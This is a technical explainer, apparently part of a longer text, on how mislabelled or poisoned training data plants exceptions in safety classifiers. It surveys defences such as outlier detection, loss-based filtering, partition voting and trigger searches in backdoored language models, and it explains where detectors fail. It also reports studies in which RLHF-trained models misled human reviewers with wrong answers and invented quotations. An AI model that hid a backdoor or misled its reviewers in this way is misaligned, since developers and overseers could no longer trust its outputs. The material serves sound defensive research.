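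Sagawa and colleagues saw networks fail to fit a rare group in this way when trained on Waterbirds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group a network classifies least accurately. With the usual weak penalty, ordinary training reached 100% on the training images and 60.0% on new ones. With a penalty 10,000 times as strong, these figures fell to 35.7% and 21.3%, while average accuracy on new images stayed above 95%. Failing to fit the rare images was harmful on Waterbirds because their labels were correct, but it would improve the filter, where the rare labels are the wrong ones.

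Earlier training can shift the balance too. A language model that has already learned to recognise fraud starts with a high estimate of harm for a fraudulent message, marked or not. As a rough picture, one can count this as $m$ extra correct labels, so that

$$p=\frac{n_1+m}{n_0+n_1+m}.$$

If $m$ is 20, then 10 counterexamples give 37.5% instead of 17%, and 30 are enough to reach 50%. The advantage shrinks if training on the faulty labels continues for long. Earlier training can also have the opposite effect if the mark appeared mostly in harmless text.

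Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how much pretraining helps on images. On Waterbirds, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 6.9% for networks trained from scratch. The gap was much smaller on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task was to recognise blond hair, with 46.9% for pretrained networks and 39.8% for those trained from scratch. CelebA has more than 30 times as many training images as Waterbirds, so its networks depended less on pretraining.

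### Giving rare examples more weight

If there are too few counterexamples, a developer can make each one count for more. Reweighting multiplies an example's loss by some factor $w$, and oversampling shows the example to the model $w$ times as often. In both cases, the formula without a penalty becomes

$$p=\frac{w\,n_1}{n_0+w\,n_1}.$$

Ten counterexamples with a weight of 5 each match 50 wrong labels, and at any higher weight the counterexamples outweigh the wrong labels. If $n_1$ is zero, however, $p$ is zero for every weight.

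Group-robust training adjusts the weights as it goes. Sagawa and colleagues' version, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. During training, groups with a high loss gain weight. An empty group has no average loss, so it has to be left out of the maximum and can't influence the model.

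Both methods can help a great deal when every group has some examples. Sagawa and colleagues compared them on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction in this set.

| Dataset | Examples in the smallest group | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
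|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and its gains depended on strong regularisation or early stopping. With the usual settings, it got the same 41.1% as ordinary training on CelebA, because both networks fitted almost every training image. Once a network fits the rare examples, their loss is close to zero, so giving them extra weight changes little.

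These methods assume that the labels are correct, so they could make the filter worse. A developer who forms groups from the mark and the given label will treat the 50 mislabelled messages as a rare group that needs more weight. In the two-feature example with the strong penalty and no counterexamples, ordinary training gives marked harmful messages a 74% probability of harm. Giving the three non-empty groups equal total weight lowers that probability to about 2%. With ten counterexamples and no penalty, equal weights and group DRO both give exactly 50%, because neither method uses any information about which of the two marked groups is labelled correctly.

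### When a network memorises its counterexamples

The frequency formula assumes that the model cannot tell one marked message from another. Large networks often can, so they may fit the counterexamples individually and keep the wrong rule for everything else.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested networks on very small rare groups. In one experiment, a network had to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, 800 of which had a watermark of varying opacity. Of the roughly 208 faces with a fairly opaque watermark, 200 were not smiling and 8 were. The network classified all 8 correctly in training, but its worst-group accuracy on new faces was 1.0%. By the frequency formula, a model that could not tell these faces apart would give each a 4% probability of smiling (8/208), so the network learned no better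 rule by memorising the eight images.

Three other datasets had a rare group of the same size, and there too the networks fitted every training image.

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 1.0% |
| Bright or dark square | Brightness of the background | 12.0% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 40.6% |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 42.1% |

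Eight counterexamples helped more in some tasks than in others. Delzer and Bender attribute part of this difference to how simple the misleading feature is, since networks tend to rely on simple features first. It is therefore likely to take more counterexamples to stop a network from relying on a conspicuous mark than on a subtle one.

A model can still memorise the examples in a rare group when the group is larger. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a wide gap between training and test accuracy on the blond men in CelebA, who make up 1% of its training images. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces such memorisation to a small set of neurons that matter greatly for the rare training examples but hardly at all for the common ones.

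A developer therefore needs to keep some counterexamples out of training to test whether the rule has changed. Delzer and Bender's validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, which made it hard to choose between models. A model that misclassifies half of the images from a rare group has a one in four chance of getting both right.

The share of counterexamples also matters in larger datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each of which usually appeared in its own colour. Worst-group accuracy was 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated. It fell to 85.1% when 20% of the images broke the pattern, 66.0% at 10% and 40.8% at 5%. At 0.5% it was zero, which shows that a few counterexamples can be no more useful than none. Those exceptions were spread over 20 combinations of class and colour, so each combination made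 up about 0.025% of the training images. The network was small and trained for only five passes through the data, so other networks may fail at a different point.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a misleading feature may still have learned the right one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which waterbirds were always on water and landbirds always on land. Its worst-group accuracy on mixed backgrounds was 38.4%. When they showed it the birds on plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, about the same as for a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds.

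Their method, deep feature reweighting, uses this. Most of a classification network turns the input into features, and the last layer weighs them with a linear rule. The researchers kept the features and trained a new last layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group.

They also varied when the network first saw the rare examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy for networks that saw none of them until the new last layer was trained, and for networks that trained on them from the start. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its misleading feature is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

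| Dataset | No rare examples in training | The same network with a new last layer | New last layer, rare examples used in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% | 58.0% |

The rare examples were more useful when the network had not already trained on them, except on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that training on an example changes the features the network computes for it, so those features no longer resemble those of new examples of the same kind. A developer with a few correctly labelled counterexamples may therefore do better to save them for training the last layer than to mix them into the main training set.

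The new last layer still needs examples from every group, so this method does not help when a group has none. The main training data can lack counterexamples, but the later, smaller set must contain them. The network must also have already learned the right feature. In another experiment, each image joined a digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit always matched the class in training. The digit was so much easier to learn that the researchers could not recover the vehicle from the network's features with high accuracy, but they could when 1% of the images broke the pattern.

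Using medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that a retrained network can do better on its worst group and still be susceptible to the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender got only moderate gains, but in most of their tests they retrained the network on just 32 images, all of which it had already seen.

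Researchers did not deliberately mislabel the marked images in any of these experiments. Wrong labels might damage the network's features more, because they reward the network for ignoring harmful content whenever the mark is present. If the network learns to do this in an early layer, a new last layer may receive little information about the harmful content.

Counterexamples can also be artificial. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method that Bender helped to develop, changes an image just enough to make the network change its answer. A teacher, either an expert or a more reliable model, then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training set, labelled with its original class. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of five methods, this one had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. The teacher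 in those tests was a model trained on balanced data, so it had already learned from the kinds of examples that the other networks lacked. According to Delzer and Bender, the method can even create examples for a group that has none, but the new labels are only as reliable as the teacher, which must not be misled by the mark.

### Exact matches, near matches and other adversarial examples

The formula $n_1/(n_0+n_1)$ applies to counterexamples that match the mislabelled messages on every feature the model can use. A marked harmful message labelled "harmful" contradicts the rule "harmful unless marked", but it may not contradict a narrower rule. Suppose all 50 mislabelled messages are fake invoices and the developer adds 100 marked messages that ask for passwords, all labelled "harmful". A flexible model can fit every label by passing marked invoices and flagging marked requests for passwords.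 The counterexamples outnumber the wrong labels two to one, but $n_1$ is still zero for invoices. To prevent this, the developer has to match the counterexamples to the mislabelled messages in topic, style and length as well.

A near match has a feature that resembles the mark but isn't identical to it. In the two-feature example, this could be a harmful message with a weaker mark, such as one at $(1,0.5)$, labelled "harmful". The table shows the smallest weights that fit all the labels if, as in an earlier example, every message must score at least 1 on the side of its label.

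| Near matches in the training data | Learned rule: harmful if | Length of the weight vector | Harmful messages pass when $x_2$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x_1-2x_2>0$ | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| At $x_2=0.5$ | $3x_1-4x_2>0$ | 5 | 0.75 |
| At $x_2=0.9$ | $19x_1-20x_2>0$ | 27.6 | 0.95 |

The near matches limit how far the exception spreads, but a message with the full mark still gets through in every row. They also make the exception harder to learn, because the model needs larger weights to separate the full mark from the near matches. With a penalty on weights or a short training run, the model may not learn the exception without more wrong labels.

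General adversarial examples, such as harmful messages with unrelated disguises, have even less effect on what the model learns about the mark. In a linear model, each disguise has its own feature and weight, so correct labels on those messages never change $w_2$ directly. A larger model might learn a broader rule, such as that attempts to look harmless are suspicious, and apply it to the mark too. But it can also learn that one disguise is an exception to the rule.

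Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a few dozen wrong labels were enough to create an exception in a safety classifier at every training-set size they tested. In their main experiment, it took about eight times as many wrong labels when near matches had correct labels. Adding correctly labelled adversarial examples of a general kind did not change the number needed.

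A model trained on a large collection of known attacks, all correctly labelled, may therefore still treat attacks with one particular mark as safe. To write counterexamples to this exception, the developer has to know what the mark is, which usually means finding some of the mislabelled messages first.

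## Defences that look for the wrong labels

Mislabelled messages that share a mark can affect training differently from ordinary messages, and this difference may help a developer find them without knowing the mark. The developer can then delete them, correct their labels or repair the trained model.

### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum prove that deleting corrupted examples and learning a robust rule are nearly the same problem. As in their robust-loss test, they assume that the learner knows which marks are possible, that no mark changes the true class, and that clean data is plentiful. Robust loss again covers all these marks.

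A filter can miss a few corrupted examples and still let the developer learn a robust rule. Suppose corrupted examples make up at most a third of the training set, and the filter returns a subset that keeps at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the clean examples, with $\varepsilon$ no higher than 10%. If some rule has a robust loss of about $\varepsilon$ on that subset, the developer can pick the rule with the lowest robust loss there, and its robust loss on new inputs will also be about $\varepsilon$. This works because most of the subset is clean. Even if every corrupted example survived, the subset would be at most 1.56 times as large as its clean part, so a rule's loss on the clean part could be at most 1.56 times its loss on the whole subset.

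The converse needs a smaller share of corrupted examples, at most a sixth. If a learning algorithm produces a robust rule even with twice the actual share of corrupted examples, a filter also exists. For instance, a robust rule would flag the 50 marked messages, which shows the developer that the labels on those messages are suspect. Manoj and Blum regard the factor of two as a limitation of their analysis. The equivalence concerns the amount of data needed. It extends to computing time only when the learner can minimise robust loss efficiently, as it can for some linear rules.

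Under these assumptions, every robust learner must solve the filtering problem, at least indirectly. But most of the solution already follows from the assumption that no mark changes the true class. Most practical methods look for statistical traces instead of requiring a list of possible marks.

### Outliers in a network's features

A mark that always appears with one label strongly predicts that label, so a network tends to amplify the mark in its internal features. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses this amplification to find mislabelled images.

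The developer first trains a network on the suspect data and records the output of one of its later layers for every training example. This output is a list of numbers called a representation, $R(x_i)$. The method takes the examples with one label, subtracts their average representation $\bar R$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

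$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

For each label, the method deletes the examples with the highest scores, then trains a new network on the rest. The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of corrupted examples, and the method deletes one and a half times that number per label. If the limit is 50, it deletes 75 messages labelled "safe" and 75 labelled "harmful" from the filter's training data. At best, these 150 messages include all 50 marked ones and 100 with correct labels.

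On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 250 mislabelled images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of marked test images. The mark could be a single pixel. After the suspect images were deleted and the network was retrained, its error rate on marked images was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. The method relied on the network amplifying the mark, and it failed on raw pixels because ordinary variation between images hid the mark.

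Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the two groups separate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the corrupted share of the examples with one label, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of each group's representations in any direction. It is enough that the group averages $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The 50 marked messages are about 1% of the 5,050 labelled "safe", so this condition requires their average to be at least 24.6 standard deviations from the harmless messages' average. With 500 marked messages, the required distance would be 8.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues say its constants are somewhat arbitrary. Still, a small group generally has to differ from the rest more than a large one does.

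Complete mislabelling usually strengthens this signal, because the network amplifies a mark that perfectly predicts the label. The signal disappears if the network represents the mislabelled messages much like the harmless ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on an attack without visible marks in the training images and found little separation between poisoned images and the rest of their class. The researchers limited the search to the class containing the 100 poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the method selected were poisoned.

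The signal also fails when most of the messages labelled "safe" are mislabelled, because the correctly labelled ones are then the outliers. An outlier score measures only how unusual an example is, so it would be just as high for the security team's imitation phishing emails, whose labels are correct.

Researchers have applied the same procedure to models that process computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks that poisoned only 1% of the training data and succeeded every time. It also warns that developers could prefer the poisoned model to a clean one. The same might happen with the filter if developers tested it on faulty labels.

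### High loss and low loss as warnings

Other methods use the loss on each training example to find wrong labels. The method in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) relies on networks' tendency to fit good examples before bad ones. Shen and Sanghavi observed this tendency on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, with 40% systematic errors and with 250 marked images.

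Their method keeps the examples with the lowest loss, trains on those, recalculates the loss on all the examples and chooses again. It tries to find both a rule $\theta$ and a subset $S$ of the $n$ examples that give

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{|S|=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of examples to keep. In linear regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round at least halves the distance to the true rule, apart from an error due to ordinary noise. The share kept must be below the share of clean examples, which must itself be large enough.

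The proof also requires every large subset of the data to contain information about every feature. Marks that never occur in ordinary data break this condition. In the two-feature example, the 9,950 unmarked messages contain no information about the weight on $x_2$, the mark. The method can still delete the marked messages, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* uses the opposite signal, unusually low loss. In all nine attacks it studied, the loss fell much faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the data), and fastest for the strongest attacks. The method first isolates the low-loss examples, then trains the network to raise its loss on them, which is called unlearning. In a filter with two classes, raising the loss on the label "safe" pushes the model's answer towards "harmful", so unlearning works much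 like correcting the label.

The two-feature example can produce either pattern, depending on how prominent the mark is. The table shows the logistic loss after one training step on the 10,000 messages, with both weights starting at zero.

| Value of $x_2$ on marked messages | Loss on ordinary messages | Loss on marked messages | Messages that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.97 | Marked ones, by high loss |
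| 20 | 0.48 | 0.47 | None |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.16 | Marked ones, by low loss |

Deleting the 50 messages with the highest loss removes exactly the marked ones in the first row, but in the last row it removes only correctly labelled messages and keeps all the marked ones. Unlearning fails in the first row instead, where it would isolate ordinary messages and damage correct answers. In the middle row, the loss hardly helps either method. A developer who doesn't know the mark can't tell in advance which row applies.

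When all the harmful adversarial inputs are labelled safe, high loss becomes a weaker sign of a wrong label, because the model can learn the one feature those inputs share. Low loss becomes a stronger sign if that feature is conspicuous, but it may never appear if the feature is subtle and the network learns it slowly. There is also little time to use the low-loss signal, because *Anti-Backdoor Learning* notes that after about 20 epochs many clean examples have a low loss too. It adds that some backdoored examples can keep a high loss even when the average loss for backdoored examples is low.

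If one wrong label becomes very common, selecting examples with low loss can even favour wrong labels over correct ones. In *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave 60% of CIFAR-10 images wrong labels that depended on the image. One class ended up with 27,634 of the 50,000 labels. Only 5,000 images belong to each class, so at least 81.9% of that class's labels were wrong. After initial training, most of the examples with the smallest loss had this label, and ordinary low-loss selection accepted them as clean.

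Zhang and colleagues improved the selection by limiting the number of examples from each class. The same limit wouldn't help the filter, because its 5,050 "safe" and 4,950 "harmful" labels are already almost balanced.

### Using a trusted set

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a method in 2018 that uses a set of examples with trusted labels to estimate how often labellers confuse each pair of classes. The developer trains a first model on the unreliable labels and averages its predictions on the trusted harmful messages to estimate how often labellers call harmful messages safe. The developer then trains a second model, adjusting its predictions for these error rates before comparing them with the unreliable labels.

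Like the earlier correction for constant error rates, this works well only if labellers miss the same share of every kind of harmful message. In the filter example, labellers miss 50 of the 5,000 harmful messages, or 1% overall. If the second model gives a marked message a probability $\eta$ of being harmful, the predicted probability of a "harmful" label is $0.99\eta$. All 50 marked messages are labelled "safe", so the best fit is still $\eta=0$. Estimating the error rate separately for marked messages would give 100%, which would show that their original labels are worthless but leave only the trusted labels to learn from.

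A trusted set may be more useful for finding the mark. If the developer independently checks about 300 random messages labelled "safe", the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50 mislabelled messages. Sampling from the whole training set would take about 600 checks for the same chance. One mislabelled message may reveal the mark, which the developer can then search for in the rest of the data.

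The trusted sample has to come from the suspect data, because a sample of ordinary mail might contain no marked messages, however carefully someone checked it. Whoever checks the sample must also recognise the harm that the first labeller missed.

### Six results on the same attacks

The methods above have different requirements, which makes their published results hard to compare. Gao and colleagues combined pixel and spatial changes in adversarial training, then tested this defence and four others against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, six of which used wrong labels.

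Two of the defences repair a network after training and need a small set of clean data. Fine-pruning removes some of the network's neurons, on the theory that a backdoor occupies spare capacity. Attention distillation retrains a copy of the network on clean data, then uses that copy as a teacher for the original. The other three act during training and need no clean data. One of them, differentially private training, limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise to the changes.

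| Defence | Needs clean data | Average accuracy on ordinary images | Average attack success rate | Lowest and highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 94.4% | 97.2% | 88.6% and 100% |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 92.2% | 79.0% | 0% and 99.9% |
| Differentially private training | No | 70.7% | 75.5% | 4.1% and 99.9% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | No | 80.5% | 61.2% | 0% and 98.8% |
| Attention distillation | Yes | 88.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% and 18.6% |
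| Composite adversarial training | No | 81.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% and 5.5% |

Anti-backdoor learning either worked very well or hardly at all in most tests. It reduced attack success to below 1% for two attacks, but left it at 88% or higher for four. With one small patch, attack success was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on CIFAR-100. The method's success probably depends on whether its first stage isolates the right examples. Gao and colleagues, who were comparing other people's methods with their own, changed the loss threshold from the original settings to improve detection, so a different choice might give different results.

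Differentially private training reduced accuracy the most, by almost 24 percentage points, but stopped only one attack. It limits each example's influence on the weights separately, so the effects of 500 marked images can still add up if they push the weights in the same direction.

Attention distillation offers a better compromise if clean data is available. It lowered accuracy by about six points, compared with 13 for composite adversarial training. Its success shows a limit of the two-feature model, in which retraining on unmarked messages could never change the weight on the mark. In a real network, the backdoor and the ordinary task probably share many weights, so retraining on clean images disturbs the backdoor as well. But one attack on CIFAR-100 still succeeded 67% of the time after attention distillation. If the supposedly clean data came unchecked from the faulty collection, retraining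 could reinforce the exception.

A 13-point drop in accuracy means 1,300 more mistakes per 10,000 images. Few developers would accept that without a strong reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Voting across partitions

Levine and Feizi proposed a practical method related to the voting learner that Hanneke and colleagues studied. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many partitions based only on the example itself. The method then trains a separate model on each partition and gives each model one vote.

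Suppose there are 1,000 partitions, and the vote on a new message is 700 for "harmful" and 300 for "safe". Adding or removing one training example affects only one partition, so it changes at most one vote. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 400 by two:

$$\frac{700-300}{2}=200.$$

An attacker therefore has to change about 200 votes to reach a tie. If the assignment rule ignores labels, changing a label also affects only one partition, so the answer withstands about 200 changed labels. Replacing a whole example can affect two partitions, because the new version may belong in a different one, so the guarantee covers about 100 replacements. The proof holds regardless of what the bad examples contain or how the models learn.

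A deceived labeller can make far more errors than this limit allows. Suppose 20,000 of a million training messages are harmful requests in a disguise that always fools the labeller. Each of the 1,000 partitions then has about 1,000 messages, including about 20 disguised requests labelled "safe". The chance that a given partition has no disguised requests is around two in a billion. All 1,000 models can therefore learn the same exception, and they may all vote "safe" on a new disguised request.

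The certificate for this wrong answer covers about 500 changed votes, more than when the vote was 700 to 300. A correctly labelled version of this dataset would differ in 20,000 labels, so the certificate doesn't apply to it. Adding partitions would help much only if there were so many that most contained no disguised messages, but then each partition would have too little data to train a useful model.

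### Searching language models for marks

A tester can also search a finished model for its mark. This is harder with language models because there are so many possible phrases, but the tester can try candidates and see which ones change the model's behaviour.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained poisoned models to state their own marks. They planted five backdoors in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. First they fine-tuned each model on its poisoned training data with questions and answers reversed, so that it learned to produce a marked prompt from a bad response. After this step alone, the models still almost never named the mark.

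They then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. The model received a description of backdoor attacks and a request that it should refuse or answer safely, and had to guess the mark. The researchers added each guess to ten test prompts and gave higher rewards to guesses that caused the bad behaviour more often, with a bonus for short guesses. Early successes were too rare to have much effect on their own, so the researchers stored successful guesses and reused them in later training. In four of the five cases, the reward rose suddenly from near zero.

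After this training, the overlap between the guesses and the true mark was 0.54 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 before. The researchers had a separate language model check incoming prompts for the suspected marks, and in another test they retrained the poisoned model on prompts containing those marks, paired with safe responses.

| Effect of the mark | Marked prompts detected, with 5% false alarms | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after retraining |
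|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers harmful requests | 99.8% | 79.4% | 4.7% |
| Model answers questions outside its permitted subject | 98.4% | 85.4% | 4.9% |
| Model answers harmful requests after training on harmless marked examples | 99.3% | 67.3% | 5.1% |
| Model writes gibberish | 80.0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Model writes insecure code | 100% | 53.6% | 0% |

An existing detector, BEAT, caught 100% of marked prompts for the first backdoor and 90% for the gibberish one, but under 2% for each of the others. Retraining worsened scores on a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, which fell by 4 to 16 points for the first three backdoors.

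These results depend on what the tester knows. Shen and colleagues assume that the tester knows what the backdoor does, though not its mark, and their method reuses the poisoned training data. The 5% is the share of ordinary prompts that the check wrongly flags, not the rate at which the method would report a backdoor in a clean model. False leads also occurred in the code experiment, where the model proposed many ordinary phrases that caused insecure code although nobody had planted them.

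*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the tester has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The tester can inspect the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but not whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers released about 800 backdoored models, based on six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Some of these models were safety classifiers that had learned the filter's exception almost exactly. Their training data labelled harmful prompts "unsafe" without the mark and "safe" with it. For the six base models, ordered from smallest to largest, the classifiers with the strongest backdoor labelled 100%, 100%, 100%, 15%, 70% and 96% of marked harmful prompts "safe". They labelled at most 14% of harmful prompts "safe" without the mark.

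The simplest search was the most successful. It added about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, to around 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success. The true mark came first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a phrase never recovered the mark, but found general-purpose phrases that bypassed the model's safety training.

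The researchers got 14 out of 28 with the true mark already in their list of candidates, and they tried every candidate in the position used during training. A real tester would have to guess both the mark and its position, so this figure isn't the rate at which a tester would find an unknown mark.

False hits were common in some models. In one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the answer to "safe", so the true mark's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In another, 22 candidates ranked above the true mark. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model so easy to fool is itself suspicious, which may help a developer decide to reject it even if the mark remains unknown.

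To separate planted marks from other phrases, they also measured how strongly small changes to an input affect the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusal. Planted marks reduced this measure more than most other successful phrases did. Keeping only candidates that lowered it to 80% or less of its normal value removed most false hits and kept nearly all the planted marks.

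Removing parts of the network was less reliable. Pruning half of the attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, cut the success rate of backdoors that bypass refusal from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that changed the tone of a response, pruning reduced general ability about as much as it weakened the backdoor. Pruning 90% of the network sometimes made these backdoors stronger.

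Marks based on meaning are harder to identify exactly. When the training data used various phrases for one public figure, mentions of other public figures also triggered the backdoor in one model, with success rates of up to 97%. A search could find that broad category but not the exact concept in the training data. Hughes and colleagues leave open how to search for a mark that a few tokens can't describe, such as a disguise that runs through a whole request.

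## When the people or models that assign labels are fooled

A disguised request can fool an honest labeller, and the developer then gets the same wrong labels that a poisoner would have planted.

The labeller may be a paid annotator or an automatic labeller, such as a language model with written instructions. In chatbot training it is often a reward model, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use in place of those ratings. Here too, a labeller with a low average error rate can still miss every request that uses a particular disguise. Suppose a sender tries 20 disguises equally often, and the labeller always recognises 19 of them but never the last. The labeller then misses 5% of the disguised requests. A filter trained on these labels will probably have the same weakness, so the sender can find the successful disguise by noticing which requests get through. If the sender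 then uses only that disguise, the labeller misses all of the disguised requests.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in science. People infer that a claim is probably true because it looks convincing, which is reasonable only while convincing claims tend to be true. Generative AI makes this inference less reliable, because developers optimise it to produce output that people find plausible.

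More labels from the same source may not help. The table shows the share of disguised requests that a majority vote would miss.

| How the disguise affects labellers | One labeller | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misses 30% of requests, independently | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| The same 30% of requests deceive everyone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Each misses 60% of requests, independently | 60% | 65% | 75% |

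A developer could instead flag a request if any labeller objects. In the last row, three labellers would then miss only 22%. But if each labeller wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, the three together will wrongly flag 14% of them. The stricter rule makes no difference in the second row, where no labeller objects to the deceptive requests.

### How often people approve wrong answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, developers train a reward model on human ratings and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise.

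Thirty-five people checked answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience checked short programs, with ten minutes for each. The reviewers earned more for correct judgements, and the students could run their own tests. The table shows how often reviewers approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
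|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely made the outputs more correct. The reviewers worked at least as hard after RLHF as before, so carelessness does not explain the change. Some wrong programs passed every test a reviewer wrote, and some wrong answers included invented quotations or statistics.

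Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF caused this. They found that the reward model for the reading questions received the question and the argument but not the passage, so it could not check the facts. The language model received only the start of the passage. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check these shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

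Chandna and colleagues corrected both problems, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in one of the two question settings. When they restored the missing-information problems and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information may therefore not fully explain the original result.

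They did not repeat the human study. Its approval rates are still evidence that people often accept wrong answers that sound right, but weak evidence about how often normal training produces such answers. The faulty reward model is also a useful example of a labeller that cannot check the facts, and so can reward an argument only for how it sounds.

People might learn to distrust a source that keeps misleading them if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with science, logic and probability questions that had two possible answers. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the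 time, and assistants with a record of bad advice 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for good advice and 48% for bad, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds were equally persuasive.

The percentages don't apply directly to annotators, because the researchers chose questions that people find difficult and a conversation gives an assistant more chances to persuade than a single message would. But if nobody tells annotators which of their "safe" labels were wrong, they are in a similar position to the participants who got no feedback.

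### What safety datasets leave unlabelled

A developer can test a labeller on a published collection of harmful requests, but the result depends on how those requests are worded. Two such collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, are widely used to test whether AI models refuse harmful requests. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that both rely too heavily on openly alarming words and phrases, which real attackers have good reason to avoid.

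Many of the requests were also repetitive. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to at least one other, and over 11% were almost exact copies. By a looser standard, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, and 16% of its requests were duplicates by the same looser standard.

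The requests in such a collection are correctly labelled as harmful, but few are in ordinary language. If labellers elsewhere marked harmful requests in ordinary language "safe", a filter trained on the collection would have few correctly labelled examples to outweigh those mistakes.

The same gap can make a labeller look better than it is. Suppose an automatic labeller catches 99% of openly worded harmful requests but only 40% of disguised ones. On a test set where 5% of the harmful requests are disguised, it catches 96% overall. If attackers disguise 90% of their requests, it catches only 46%.

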